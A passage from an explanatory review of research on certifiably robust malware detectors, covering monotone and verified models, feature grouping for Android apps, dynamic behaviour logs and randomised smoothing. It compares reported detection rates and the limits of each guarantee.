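| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone | 1.78% | 8.8% | 0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
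| Verified for one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Verified for one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

The monotone detector was nearly perfect against insertions but had almost no guarantee against deletions. The network verified for one branch averaged 92.27% across insertion in one branch and the two kinds of deletion. The deletion figures may be too low for all the detectors, because some of the deletions would break the malware.

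Chen and colleagues also tried attacks outside these limits, checking in a test system that the files stayed malicious. By moving the exploit to another place in the document, they got every file past a monotone detector with 100 trees, changing at most ten features. Evading the network verified for one branch took at least 159 changes. The last network in the table still caught 44% of the files after three weeks, but the search had stalled, and a better search might have succeeded.

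The guarantees also assume that the attacker starts with a malicious file. When the researchers instead put malicious content into benign documents, the network verified for one branch detected none of the 250 files. The 100-tree monotone detector detected 48.8%, and the last network in the table detected 50.8%.

### Features closer to what a program does

Another approach uses features that depend more directly on a program's function. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection by Reducing the Impact of Spurious Correlations* (Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy, 2024) groups Drebin's features by how strongly they occur together in the training apps. It replaces each group with one feature that switches on only when enough of the group is present. An attacker then has to add several related features to change one input to the detector.

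The new detector caught 77.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 87.2% for the original Drebin, at nearly the same false alarm rate. Against an attacker who could query it ten times per app, it caught 87.0% of the altered malware in the test, while the original caught 26.8%. Against an attacker who knew the model and the groups, its detection rate fell to 13.8%, compared with 6.6% for an evenly weighted detector and zero for the original. The groups make evasion harder, but some of them still have negative weights, so an attacker can add content that lowers the detector's score.

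Bostani and colleagues interpret the groups as functions of an app, but they identified them from correlations, without analysing the code. The group that counted most strongly towards a benign classification contained several Alibaba and Taobao web addresses and the names of app screens. These could reflect code that one company reuses in its apps, which would make the group an artefact of the dataset.

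Detectors can also run a program and record its behaviour. Incer and colleagues included file, process and registry operations observed in a test system. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author can't easily avoid those operations. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotone constraint to a log of a program's actions. New entries can raise the malice score but never lower it, so harmless activity cannot cancel earlier evidence, and the detector can flag the program while it is still running.

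This protection assumes that the malicious actions appear in the log. Malware can check whether it is running in a virtual machine and not perform its harmful actions there. The log then contains no evidence of those actions for a monotone detector to use.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee without requiring the classifier to be monotone. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large, a sufficiently small change to the input cannot change the outcome of the vote.

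Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied this to the EMBER features of Windows programs. They set some groups of features to zero in each copy and added noise to some of the others. They then calculated the size of change that the vote should withstand as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In their example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, which gives p ≈ 0.78. With σ = 0.3, R is about 0.23.

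The guarantee therefore covers attackers who move the feature list by a straight-line distance of less than 0.23. If the features keep their original scale, increasing any count by one exceeds this limit. The formula also comes from work on images in which every input value receives noise. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and erase others, so the original proof does not automatically apply.

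Their experiments provide little evidence about real attacks. They used software to rewrite malware without changing what it does, but the unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. Large differences appeared only after they also disturbed the feature lists at random. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. Random disturbances are usually much easier to withstand than changes an attacker has chosen.

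Other researchers have applied smoothing directly to a file's bytes, which avoids feature lists that match no real program. Herzog and colleagues point out that the resulting certificates also cover only edits up to a certain size. They therefore exclude many of the additions that a monotone detector can withstand.
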